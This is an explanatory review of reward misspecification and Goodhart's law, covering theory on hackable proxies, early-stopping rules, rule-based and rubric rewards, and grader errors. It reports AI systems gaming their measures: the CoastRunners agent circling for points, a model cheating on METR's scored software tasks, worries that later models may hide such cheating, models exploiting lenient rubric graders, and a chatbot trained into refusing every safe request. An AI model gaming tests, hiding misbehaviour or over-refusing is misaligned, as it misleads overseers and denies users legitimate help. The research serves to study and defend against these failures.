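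Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by measuring how far a policy's choices of action differed from those of a small network that behaved acceptably. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. The best result was 89%, but each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

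The researchers chose the nine faults, so five out of nine does not estimate how often real designers go wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a fault that nobody planted. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course.

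### Four ways for a measure to fail

People who play CoastRunners generally want to finish, so among them a high score probably goes with a good race. That link broke when an agent optimised only for points. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that can break such a link: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant comes from selecting on a noisy measure. Suppose the robot's owner tests a hundred versions of its software for one shift each and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score depends partly on the software and partly on luck, such as an empty pavement or a helpful doorman. The winner is probably a good version that also had a lucky shift.

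How much of its lead is real? Write M for a version's measured score, G for its true value and N for the noise, all counted from the average, so that

M = G + N.

Suppose G and N are independent and follow the same distribution, for example normal distributions with equal variance. The winner scores M = 20. Nothing about the sum distinguishes G from N, so their expected values, given that they add up to 20, must be the same. Each is therefore 10, and in general

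E[G | M = m] = m / 2.

If the true value G and the noise N are independent and have the same distribution, half of the apparent gain is real. If they are independent and normal but have different variances, the real share is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)), so a quarter of the gain is real when the noise has three times the variance of the true value.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to overcome, using Bayes' rule. The owner can correct her expectations by halving every score, but the same version will still rank first. Her choice can change if she tested some versions for one shift and others for thirty, because she should then reduce the scores from the shorter tests more.

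With normal noise, a higher score still means a higher expected true value, so choosing the winner disappoints the owner without harming her. But if one of the hundred versions has a faulty counter that adds 1,000 deliveries, that version wins, and its expected true value is only average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how probable very large errors are, which is described by the tail of the distribution. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful, and find that long tails favour the strong form.

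A hand-written reward fits the simple model badly. Luck averages out over many shifts, but the difference between the owner's formula and her wishes does not. That difference is a fixed error for each policy, and there is no reason to expect it to be normally distributed or independent of the true value. In the robot's case, the formula overrates the policies that hit people most.

In the extremal variant, optimisation moves into a region where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. A formula can fail in the same way if its author has only seen ordinary cases. At walking pace, customers like a slightly faster robot, so the owner might add a point for each extra kilometre per hour. The formula would still add that point at 40 kilometres per hour,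 a dangerous speed on a pavement. The lagoon in CoastRunners is probably another example, since few people would have played that way.

The causal variant arises when a measure correlates with a goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but rewarding length makes a language model's answers longer without making them more informative.

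Adversarial failures occur when another party with its own aims reacts to the measure. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras. The four mechanisms often occur together, so it is not always possible to assign a failure to just one.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but still safe, whatever route training takes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined when this is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

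J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is truly worth 1 point.

- If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable. A plan with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return.
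- If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 proxy point against 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, but 1 true point against 2.

Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room it includes. Giving unequal rooms the same value can also be unsafe. A proxy that gives 1 point per room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3. In that case, the attic and bedroom together have a higher proxy return than the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but a lower true return (2.5 against 3).

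The examples so far assume that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it may also choose at random, even the safe case fails. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom ranks the first robot higher, with 1 point against an average of 0.9, although the first robot's true return is 1 and the second's is 1.9.

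Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so each reward has a direction in which its return increases fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small adjustment to the policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Such adjustments are still possible when only policies with nearly the best proxy return are considered, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

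The theorem holds for any mistake, however small. If the owner deducts 29 points for a collision when the true figure is 30, the two rewards are hackable. A policy with one more expected collision and 2.95 more expected deliveries gains half a point under the proxy and loses half a point under the true reward, which is a trivial loss. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts harmless cases, where a policy with a low proxy return happens to have a high true return but would never be reached in training. Under a milder definition, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take from a 2024 paper, a proxy is hackable only if the best policy under it earns less true reward than a known reference policy.

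If the set of policies is finite, a second theorem shows that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies that used to differ have the same return. The resulting proxy treats those policies as equal but does not reverse the ranking of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or treat them as equal, and none of these gives the kind of proxy the theorem promises.

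This guarantee has limited practical use, because building the proxy requires the true reward, which the designer does not have, and the resulting proxy may be hardly simpler. In a world with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could rate exactly one pair of the four deterministic policies as equal without rating all four as equal.

Skalse and colleagues assume a finite world and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Their theorem about all policies also requires that the agent can adjust its behaviour in each state independently. A neural network with fewer parameters than the world has states cannot do that, so the theorem may not cover it, and they only partly account for such cases. Still, the burden of proof is on a designer who claims that her simplified reward is safe to optimise without limit.

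Even a correct reward can mislead if the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares two models of how the world responds to actions, with the reward held fixed. It proves that in large sets of policies, there is almost always a policy that does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. There is no matching guarantee for simulators on finite sets, but the paper gives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of the problem cannot occur. Agents trained in simulators, as in all the traffic experiments above, can therefore go wrong through both the reward and the simulator.

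### What the formula leaves out

These theorems concern whether a proxy can fail, not how badly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the damage from one common mistake, a reward that omits some of what a person cares about. In their model, the person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy includes some of these attributes and omits at least one.

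Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and her utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and quality. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and quality (the starting values here are invented) and shifts resources evenly from the two omitted attributes to the two counted ones.

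| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, a small loss of diversity brings a large gain in revenue, so both the proxy reward and the overall value rise. Later, each further gain in revenue is worth less than the diversity lost to get it. Nothing in the proxy stops this trade-off, so it continues until the omitted attributes reach their minimum.

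Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. That minimum may be tolerable, but their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level. Roughly, the person must be unable to make up for a growing loss in one attribute with gains in others, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds if, for example, each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it requires, the more of it there is.

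Limited resources and diminishing returns are common, so those assumptions of the theorem are realistic for many tasks. Unlimited optimisation of a fixed formula is less realistic, because training runs end and people can switch a system off or change its reward. In many cases the possible harm is also limited. A parcel robot that ignores lawns can do serious damage, but at worst it ruins every lawn in town.

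One remedy in the paper is to keep all the omitted attributes as they were, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard because the designer would need to protect things she has not listed and may not have thought of. The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most to the person, relative to the resources they require. This guarantees improvement for a short while, provided that the robot never destroys anything without using the freed resources, and that it changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot might waste the freed resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

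This is an argument for revising a reward while it is in use. Unlike the edits that worried Knox and colleagues, these revisions follow changes in the person's own priorities as the world changes.

Omissions from the reward also matter for language models. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final answer may give a valid proof and an invented argument the same score. Rubrics add criteria, but models can learn to satisfy them without doing better work.

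### Why the true reward first rises and then falls

In many of these examples, the true reward improves for a while before it drops. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. Each reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy roughly along the path that increases the reward fastest.

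A simplified version with the parcel robot has only two coordinates, deliveries and collisions per shift. Suppose a half-trained robot delivers 5 parcels and hits 2 things. With weights of 10 per delivery and −5 per collision, the proxy return rises fastest if the robot adds two deliveries for each collision it avoids. Following this direction leads to 9 deliveries and no collisions, which is the careful policy described earlier. This policy is at the edge of what is possible, because the robot cannot hit fewer than zero things and we assume that each further delivery adds one collision. Moving along the edge still raises the proxy return by 10 − 5 = 5 points per delivery, until the robot reaches the fast policy.

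| Policy | Deliveries | Collisions | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained | 5 | 2 | 40 | −10 |
| Careful | 9 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Fast | 12 | 3 | 105 | 30 |

Before it meets the edge, the robot's policy moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. At the edge the path has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true return. Here each step along the edge lowers it by 30 − 10 = 20 points. If the true penalty for a collision were 8 instead of 30, each step would raise the true return by 2 points, and the fast policy would be better, with 96 points against 90.

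A larger angle between the true and proxy rewards makes a drop in the true reward more likely. So does more optimisation, because each turn in the path takes it further from the proxy's direction. The drop can be severe even when the angle is small. In the three-state trap that Marklund and colleagues describe, the two rewards are only about three degrees apart when drawn as vectors with one coordinate per state, but the edge that the agent follows is almost perpendicular to both.

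To see how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and worlds with random connections. For each world they drew two rewards at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then gradually increased the pressure to optimise each proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. Drops may be more or less common with hand-written rewards than with random ones in toy worlds, because the errors people make when they write rewards are not random.

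### A rule for stopping in time

If the true return peaks at the edge, the obvious idea is to stop there. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that needs only an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector).

The left-hand side is largest when the path follows the proxy's direction, and it shrinks as the path turns away. Once it falls below the right-hand side, further training would decrease at least one reward within θ of the proxy. The designer cannot tell which reward within θ is the true one, so the rule stops training.

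In the robot's two-coordinate picture, the proxy vector (10, −5) has a length of about 11.2, and its angle to the true reward (10, −30) is 45 degrees. The threshold is therefore 11.2 × 0.71 ≈ 7.9. On the first stretch, the proxy return rises by 11.2 points per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the edge, it rises by only 3.5, so training stops at the careful policy. The rule can also stop training too soon. If the true penalty is 8 but the owner still allows for an angle of 45 degrees, she gets 90 points instead of a possible 96.

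In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. That is a large loss when four runs in five would have had no drop anyway. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

The rule assumes that the designer can measure how far the policy has moved, which requires knowing how often it takes each action in each state. A computer can calculate this for small worlds, but for large ones it has to estimate it from many runs, which takes more computation and introduces some error. The derivation also assumes that each further step yields less proxy reward per unit of distance than the last. If real training breaks this assumption, the rule may stop it at a poor point, but the true reward still does not fall. The limit on the angle, θ, matters more, because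 the rule may give no protection at all if the designer sets it too low. Setting it correctly requires some knowledge of the true reward, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from expert judgements, so the designer still has to ask people what they want.

### Stronger models and automatically scored tasks

Pan and colleagues trained networks that are tiny by current standards, so their warning about more capable agents was partly an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expected no adversarial failures in its own experiments, because the language models of 2022 were not powerful enough to actively manipulate a measure, but it cautioned that this could change.

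METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. As with a hand-written reward, a fixed procedure decides whether the model has succeeded, so it can register success when the model has not done the work as intended. METR calls it cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In a June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up, and the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those attempts (METR, 2026).

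| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Part of the difficulty is that the test has few long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not think the model was far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

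Unlike Pan and colleagues, METR did not train the model on these tasks or compare versions of different sizes, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that it changed no conclusions because of this review. The evaluation still shows that a capable model can earn success marks on automatically scored tasks in ways the task designers did not intend, often enough to make the score hard to interpret.

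METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt enough to catch. It would be more worried if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If they had, the count of detected cheating would be another measure that no longer reflected what it was meant to measure.

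## Written rules as training labels, and what their readability is worth

The parcel robot's reward can include collisions because a sensor detects them. The rule "do not be judgemental" is as easy to write down as a penalty for collisions, but no sensor detects whether a chatbot's refusal is judgemental. Before developers can train a language model on such a rule, a person or a model has to read each answer and decide whether it complies.

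### From human raters to language-model graders

For Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind presented in 2022, researchers wrote rules of behaviour, human raters marked the answers that broke them, and DeepMind trained a separate reward model on these marks. Wang and Xiong (2025) report in *AUTORULE* that optimising this model together with a model of general preferences reduced the number of violations. The labelling covered more than 14,000 conversations, according to Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*.

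In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic used a language model to do much of the labelling. The model chooses between answers according to written principles, and its choices become preference labels for training a reward model. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful.

Both methods train the chatbot on a neural network's imitation of the rules, which can be inaccurate. Mu and colleagues had human annotators rate four answers to each prompt, and a chatbot trained on the results refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the safe prompts had included a needless refusal as an example of a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers repaired the data by hand, but they found the fault only after a full training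 run. In their alternative, Rule Based Rewards, a language model applies the rules directly while the chatbot trains.

### How OpenAI turned a policy into a score

Under the paper's policy, the chatbot should comply with safe requests, refuse harmful ones briefly, and decline with sympathy when a user asks about ways of harming themselves. Mu and colleagues broke this policy into 21 propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgemental language". They specified which propositions should hold for each of the three kinds of request. When refusing to write malware, for example, the chatbot should apologise, state that it cannot help, and add nothing else.

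The grader is a language model trained only to be helpful. It receives the request, the answer and one proposition, along with instructions to reply only yes or no. The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a feature.

Further features are the probabilities that an answer belongs to each of five classes, ranging from ideal to disallowed. A program calculates each one by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescales the five results so that they add up to one. Because the probabilities are multiplied, one bad trait lowers the result even if the other traits are good. If the grader gives a refusal a probability of 1 for apologising, 1 for declining and 0.9 for being judgemental, its result for the ideal class is 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 before rescaling.

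The total reward for an answer is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, the φs are the features, and the ws are their weights. N is between 18 and 23, depending on the kind of request.

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, including an ideal one and several with specified flaws. Because they had asked for the flaws, they could rank the answers from the policy without consulting anybody. A computer then looked for the weights that minimise, over all pairs of a better answer a and a worse answer b,

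max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)).

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 1.0 to a plain refusal and 1.5 to a refusal that lectures the user. With all weights at zero, this pair contributes a loss of 1 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. If "judgemental" instead has a weight of −2, and the grader puts its probability at 0 for the plain refusal and 0.9 for the lecture, the lecture's total falls to 1.5 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.3. That is more than one point below the plain refusal's 1.0, so the loss is zero.

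This fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per kind of request were enough. The researchers also labelled 518 answers by hand, but used them only to tune the grader's instructions. The reward is only partly hand-written, since people wrote the rules and rankings but not the weights.

### What an F1 of 97.1 measures

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first learned only from human judgements of helpfulness, the second from those judgements and the repaired human safety labels, and the third from the same judgements and the rules. Researchers on the team rated the answers without knowing which version had written them. They judged that 283 of the prompts should get a helpful answer and 70 a refusal.

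| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1, human raters | F1, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is high only when both are high. The model trained with the rules had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels because it refused far fewer safe requests. The model trained on human labels produced less disallowed content, so a developer who worries more about harmful answers than needless refusals might choose it.

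More surprisingly, the model with no safety training came second. It trailed the winner by 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.7, so this test hardly separates the two. The test was also easy for it, because only a fifth of the prompts called for a refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, an automatic check found 69% of its answers free of disallowed content, compared with 96% for the model trained with the rules and almost 100% for the one trained with human labels.

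The automatic scores use the same propositions as the training reward, so errors in the grader could inflate the scores of the model trained on it. The human ratings avoid this problem, but the raters belonged to the project and were applying its policy. The 97.1 therefore measures how closely the model followed that policy, which users might disagree with.

Two further experiments tested parts of the method on a smaller model. A model trained on only 518 human-labelled answers had an automatic F1 of 81.5, against 94.1 with the rules, although different annotators produced the labels. When the researchers set the weights by hand, F1 was about 93, so fitting them added only about one point.

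### Exact checks and extracted rules

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained with simpler rules. One reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and another on whether the model put its reasoning between the prescribed markers. According to Wang and Xiong, DeepSeek used these rules instead of a neural reward model to reduce reward hacking. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, which gives the model less to exploit than a neural network's score would. Most requests have no known solution, so in 2025 and 2026 researchers extended written rules to them by writing a separate rubric for each prompt.

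Good rules take expertise to write, so Wang and Xiong's method, AutoRule, extracts them from preference labels. It gives DeepSeek-R1 two answers and the label showing which one was preferred, and has the model reason step by step about why. The model then turns each chain of reasoning into rules and merges duplicates, which cuts the list to 1–2% of its original length. Wang and Xiong used 256 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model supplied the preferences. One resulting rule is "Validate answers against provided context and avoid unsupported extrapolation."

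During AutoRule training, a small language model marks each rule as met or not met. The rule reward is ten times the fraction of rules met, minus 7.5, so an answer that meets 80% of the rules gains 0.5 points and one that meets 60% loses 1.5. AutoRule adds this rule reward to the score of a learned reward model.

Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with and without these rules. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a version of GPT-4, AutoRule won 21.6% of comparisons after correction for length, and the best baseline won 16.8%. On UltraFeedback's test prompts, the gain was about one percentage point. For MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, they extracted rules from half of the questions and tested on the other half. The second-turn score rose from 7.38 to 7.83, while the first-turn score fell from 7.98 to 7.88.

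Much of the AlpacaEval gain depended on an instruction that the researchers added by hand, which was to count a rule as met only if the answer was also concise. Two runs without this instruction had win rates of 16.5% and 14.5%, slightly below the best baseline. The evidence on reward hacking is also mixed. In longer runs, the UltraFeedback win rate declined for two of the baselines but not for AutoRule. It also did not decline for a baseline without rules that Wang and Xiong had tuned to control length, although AutoRule did better than that baseline on AlpacaEval.

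### Four advantages claimed for written rules

Supporters claim that written rules make it possible to trace a score to its causes, change one rule without relabelling any data, and measure errors rule by rule, and that they let outsiders contest what a system optimises. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

A developer can trace a bad score to a rule by multiplying each feature by its weight and seeing which rule lowered the score most. Learned rewards can also be made traceable by building them as decision trees, in which a few yes-or-no questions lead to a number. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, claim that such trees help with tracing, verifying and explaining a reward. In a later experiment on flying a simulated jet, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour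 by Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance is lost by using a readable tree, as a percentage of the gap between random flying and flying trained on the true reward. Trees with about 20 endpoints typically lost 12%, 4% and 5% on the three tasks, while neural networks lost almost nothing. A program supplied the preferences, and no pilot tried to use the trees.

The claim about changing a rule has partial support. Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, without relabelling anything, and the automatic F1 rose from 87.7 to 94.2. This shows that a whole set of rules can correct for outdated labels. They did not test whether editing one rule changes only the corresponding behaviour. Even a small edit would require another training run.

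Measuring each rule's error rate separately has been the easiest benefit to demonstrate. On the hand-labelled answers, the largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average, ranging from 99.6% for threatening language to 82.9% for whether an answer complied fully. A grader built with about 0.5% of the computing power averaged 74.8%, but it was right only 29% of the time about whether an answer stated that the chatbot could not help. The average alone would not have revealed this failure, and an even smaller grader got the same rule right 94% of the time. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tuned the grader's instructions on the same answers.

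The fourth benefit remains a proposal. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) recommends that developers publish a "reward report" for each system trained by reinforcement learning. Each report would state the goal, the reward and how its features are measured, the known ways of failing, and the options the designers rejected. A change log would record later revisions. Regulators could audit the choices, and people harmed by a system could use the report in court. The white paper describes what such reports should contain but does not test whether outsiders can use them.

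Most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined described their rewards incompletely. Mu and colleagues published their propositions and code, so anyone can dispute the rule that a refusal should include an apology. But they say their policy is only an example and does not reflect any real one, so outsiders cannot learn from it which rules a product follows.

### Can people spot a bad reward by reading it?

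A reader can contest or correct a reward only if she can recognise a bad one. In 2021, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* found no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand a reward function.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested this directly with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. They watched 12 recorded runs, ranked from best to worst, of the Hungry Thirsty task, in which an agent must eat and drink. They then chose between pairs of reward functions, most of which were people's attempts from Booth and colleagues' study or rescaled versions of them. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward did better. When participants saw only the reward functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. When they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed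 with the ranking, they chose correctly 93% of the time.

The researchers deliberately chose confusing pairs, such as rewards on different scales, so 65% may underestimate how well people do with ordinary ones. Three participants also made no mistakes even without help. Still, these were specialists reading very short formulas, and spending longer on them did not reliably help. People who write the rewards themselves have similar difficulty. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), agents reached a landing pad in 20% of attempts when people tuned the reward without such a score, and in 63% when they used one.

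Decision trees offer a more hopeful example. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) learned a reward for a cart that must balance a pole without leaving its track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge, so the tree's splits almost all tested the angle of the pole. Agents trained on this reward scored up to the maximum of 200 from the normal starting position. From the edge of the track, they scored about 8, while agents trained on the true reward scored 172. Kalra and Brown could see from the tree, before training any agent, that the limit on the cart's position was missing. A neural network learned from the same data had the same fault, but they could find it only by training an agent.

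A similar fault appeared in Beam Rider, an Atari game about shooting enemy ships. The tree gave no reward for frames in which a ship had just been hit, apparently because a hit produces the same yellow flash as losing a life. Agents trained on the tree learned to stay alive and never fire.

In both cases, however, the readers were the researchers, who knew the true reward and what to look for. Kalra and Brown call their results mixed. A tree with four levels of questions was already hard to interpret. On the Atari games, averaging over all the endpoints of the tree performed best, but this makes it impossible to trace a reward to a few decisions.

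Readability can make people worse at correcting a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of features, like many hand-written rewards. Some participants could see the weights and others saw only the predictions. People who saw a model with two features and their weights were best at predicting its output. But people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced unusual flats, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

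The cause seems to be too much information, because the difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out the unusual flats. The participants were members of the public judging prices, so reward designers may do better. But designers also have to notice unusual cases, without anyone pointing them out in advance.

### Readable rules, opaque graders

The main objection to calling these rewards readable is that the grader is a neural network, as hard to inspect as the reward model it replaces. The rule is about "judgemental language", but the chatbot earns or loses reward according to what the grader classifies as judgemental. Mu and colleagues' results support this objection. When they used smaller graders with the same rules, the trained chatbots refused more safe requests, which nobody could have predicted from the rules alone.

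Graders are not always consistent either. Wang and Xiong had theirs judge the same answers 100 times with random variation switched on. On average, about 83% of the verdicts on a rule agreed with the majority. They regard this as highly consistent, but about one verdict in six differed from the majority. They switched the variation off during training, which makes verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct.

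One reply is that graders make fewer mistakes on narrow questions. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate when they look for a specific trait, such as an apology, than when they rate an answer against a long policy. Wang and Xiong add that yes-or-no verdicts are less prone to error than finely graded scores. Developers can also measure how often the grader is wrong and use a better one if necessary. But they measure accuracy on answers written before training. Training then favours whatever answers the grader overrates, so the grader may be less accurate on answers written after training.

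The second part of the objection would apply even to a perfect grader. Rules that are each sensible can together create an incentive that nobody intended. In Hungry Thirsty, for example, the four readable numbers made it best to keep drinking and never eat.

Mu and colleagues' answer was to test the total reward before training. They set aside some of the ranked answers and counted how often a flawed answer scored higher than the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for requests that called for a brief refusal and 1.5% for safe requests. With the smallest, the figures were 5% and 33%. The test takes little compute, but it covers only flaws that the researchers thought of. It also works just as well on a reward that nobody can read, so it supports testing rewards more than writing them as rules.

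The learned helpfulness score is another opaque part of the sum, but developers may not need it where the rules matter most. When Mu and colleagues removed it for safety-related prompts, the automatic F1 fell only from 94.1 to 92.7.

Some of a chatbot's behaviour cannot be predicted from any reward alone, because it also depends on the conversations used in training. With the original mix of prompts, the chatbot was poor at declining sympathetically when users mentioned self-harm. The researchers improved this by including more such conversations in training, without changing any rules.

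## How models score well on written rules without doing better work

When every prompt has its own rubric, the reward is usually the share of the available points that an answer earns:

score = (weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of the criteria).

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the rubric has four criteria worth 10 points in total. A short, correct answer meets two of them. A longer answer meets all four but recommends ten times the safe dose of medicine.

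| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a medicine that lowers fever | 4 | Met | Met |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 3 | Met | Met |
| Explains why the body produces a fever | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Says when to call a doctor | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 10/10 = 1 |

The dangerous answer wins because no criterion mentions doses, so training on this rubric would favour it.

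*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that also allows negative weights, for traits an answer should avoid. An answer without the trait earns the absolute value of the weight. If the rubric's author adds "recommends an unsafe dose" with a weight of −5, the total becomes 15. The short answer then scores (7 + 5)/15 = 0.8 and the long one 10/15 = 0.67. This ranks the answers correctly, but only because the rubric's author anticipated unsafe doses.

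Three kinds of error can make a rubric score misleading. The rubric may omit something important, such as the dose of a medicine. The grader may pass an answer that fails a criterion, for example by counting two warning signs as three. Or a criterion may reject good work, for example by requiring one brand of medicine when another works just as well. A better grader would count the warning signs correctly, but even a perfect grader applying the rubric as written would ignore the dose and require the brand.

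### Graders that give credit too easily

In a study released in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers with the same rubrics. The panel's grades did not affect training.

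On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on about 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% in both fields. To see how training affected these grading errors, the researchers compared the model's answers every 25 training steps. They calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria for which all three panel members denied credit.

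| Field | Wrong credits, weak grader | Wrong credits, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

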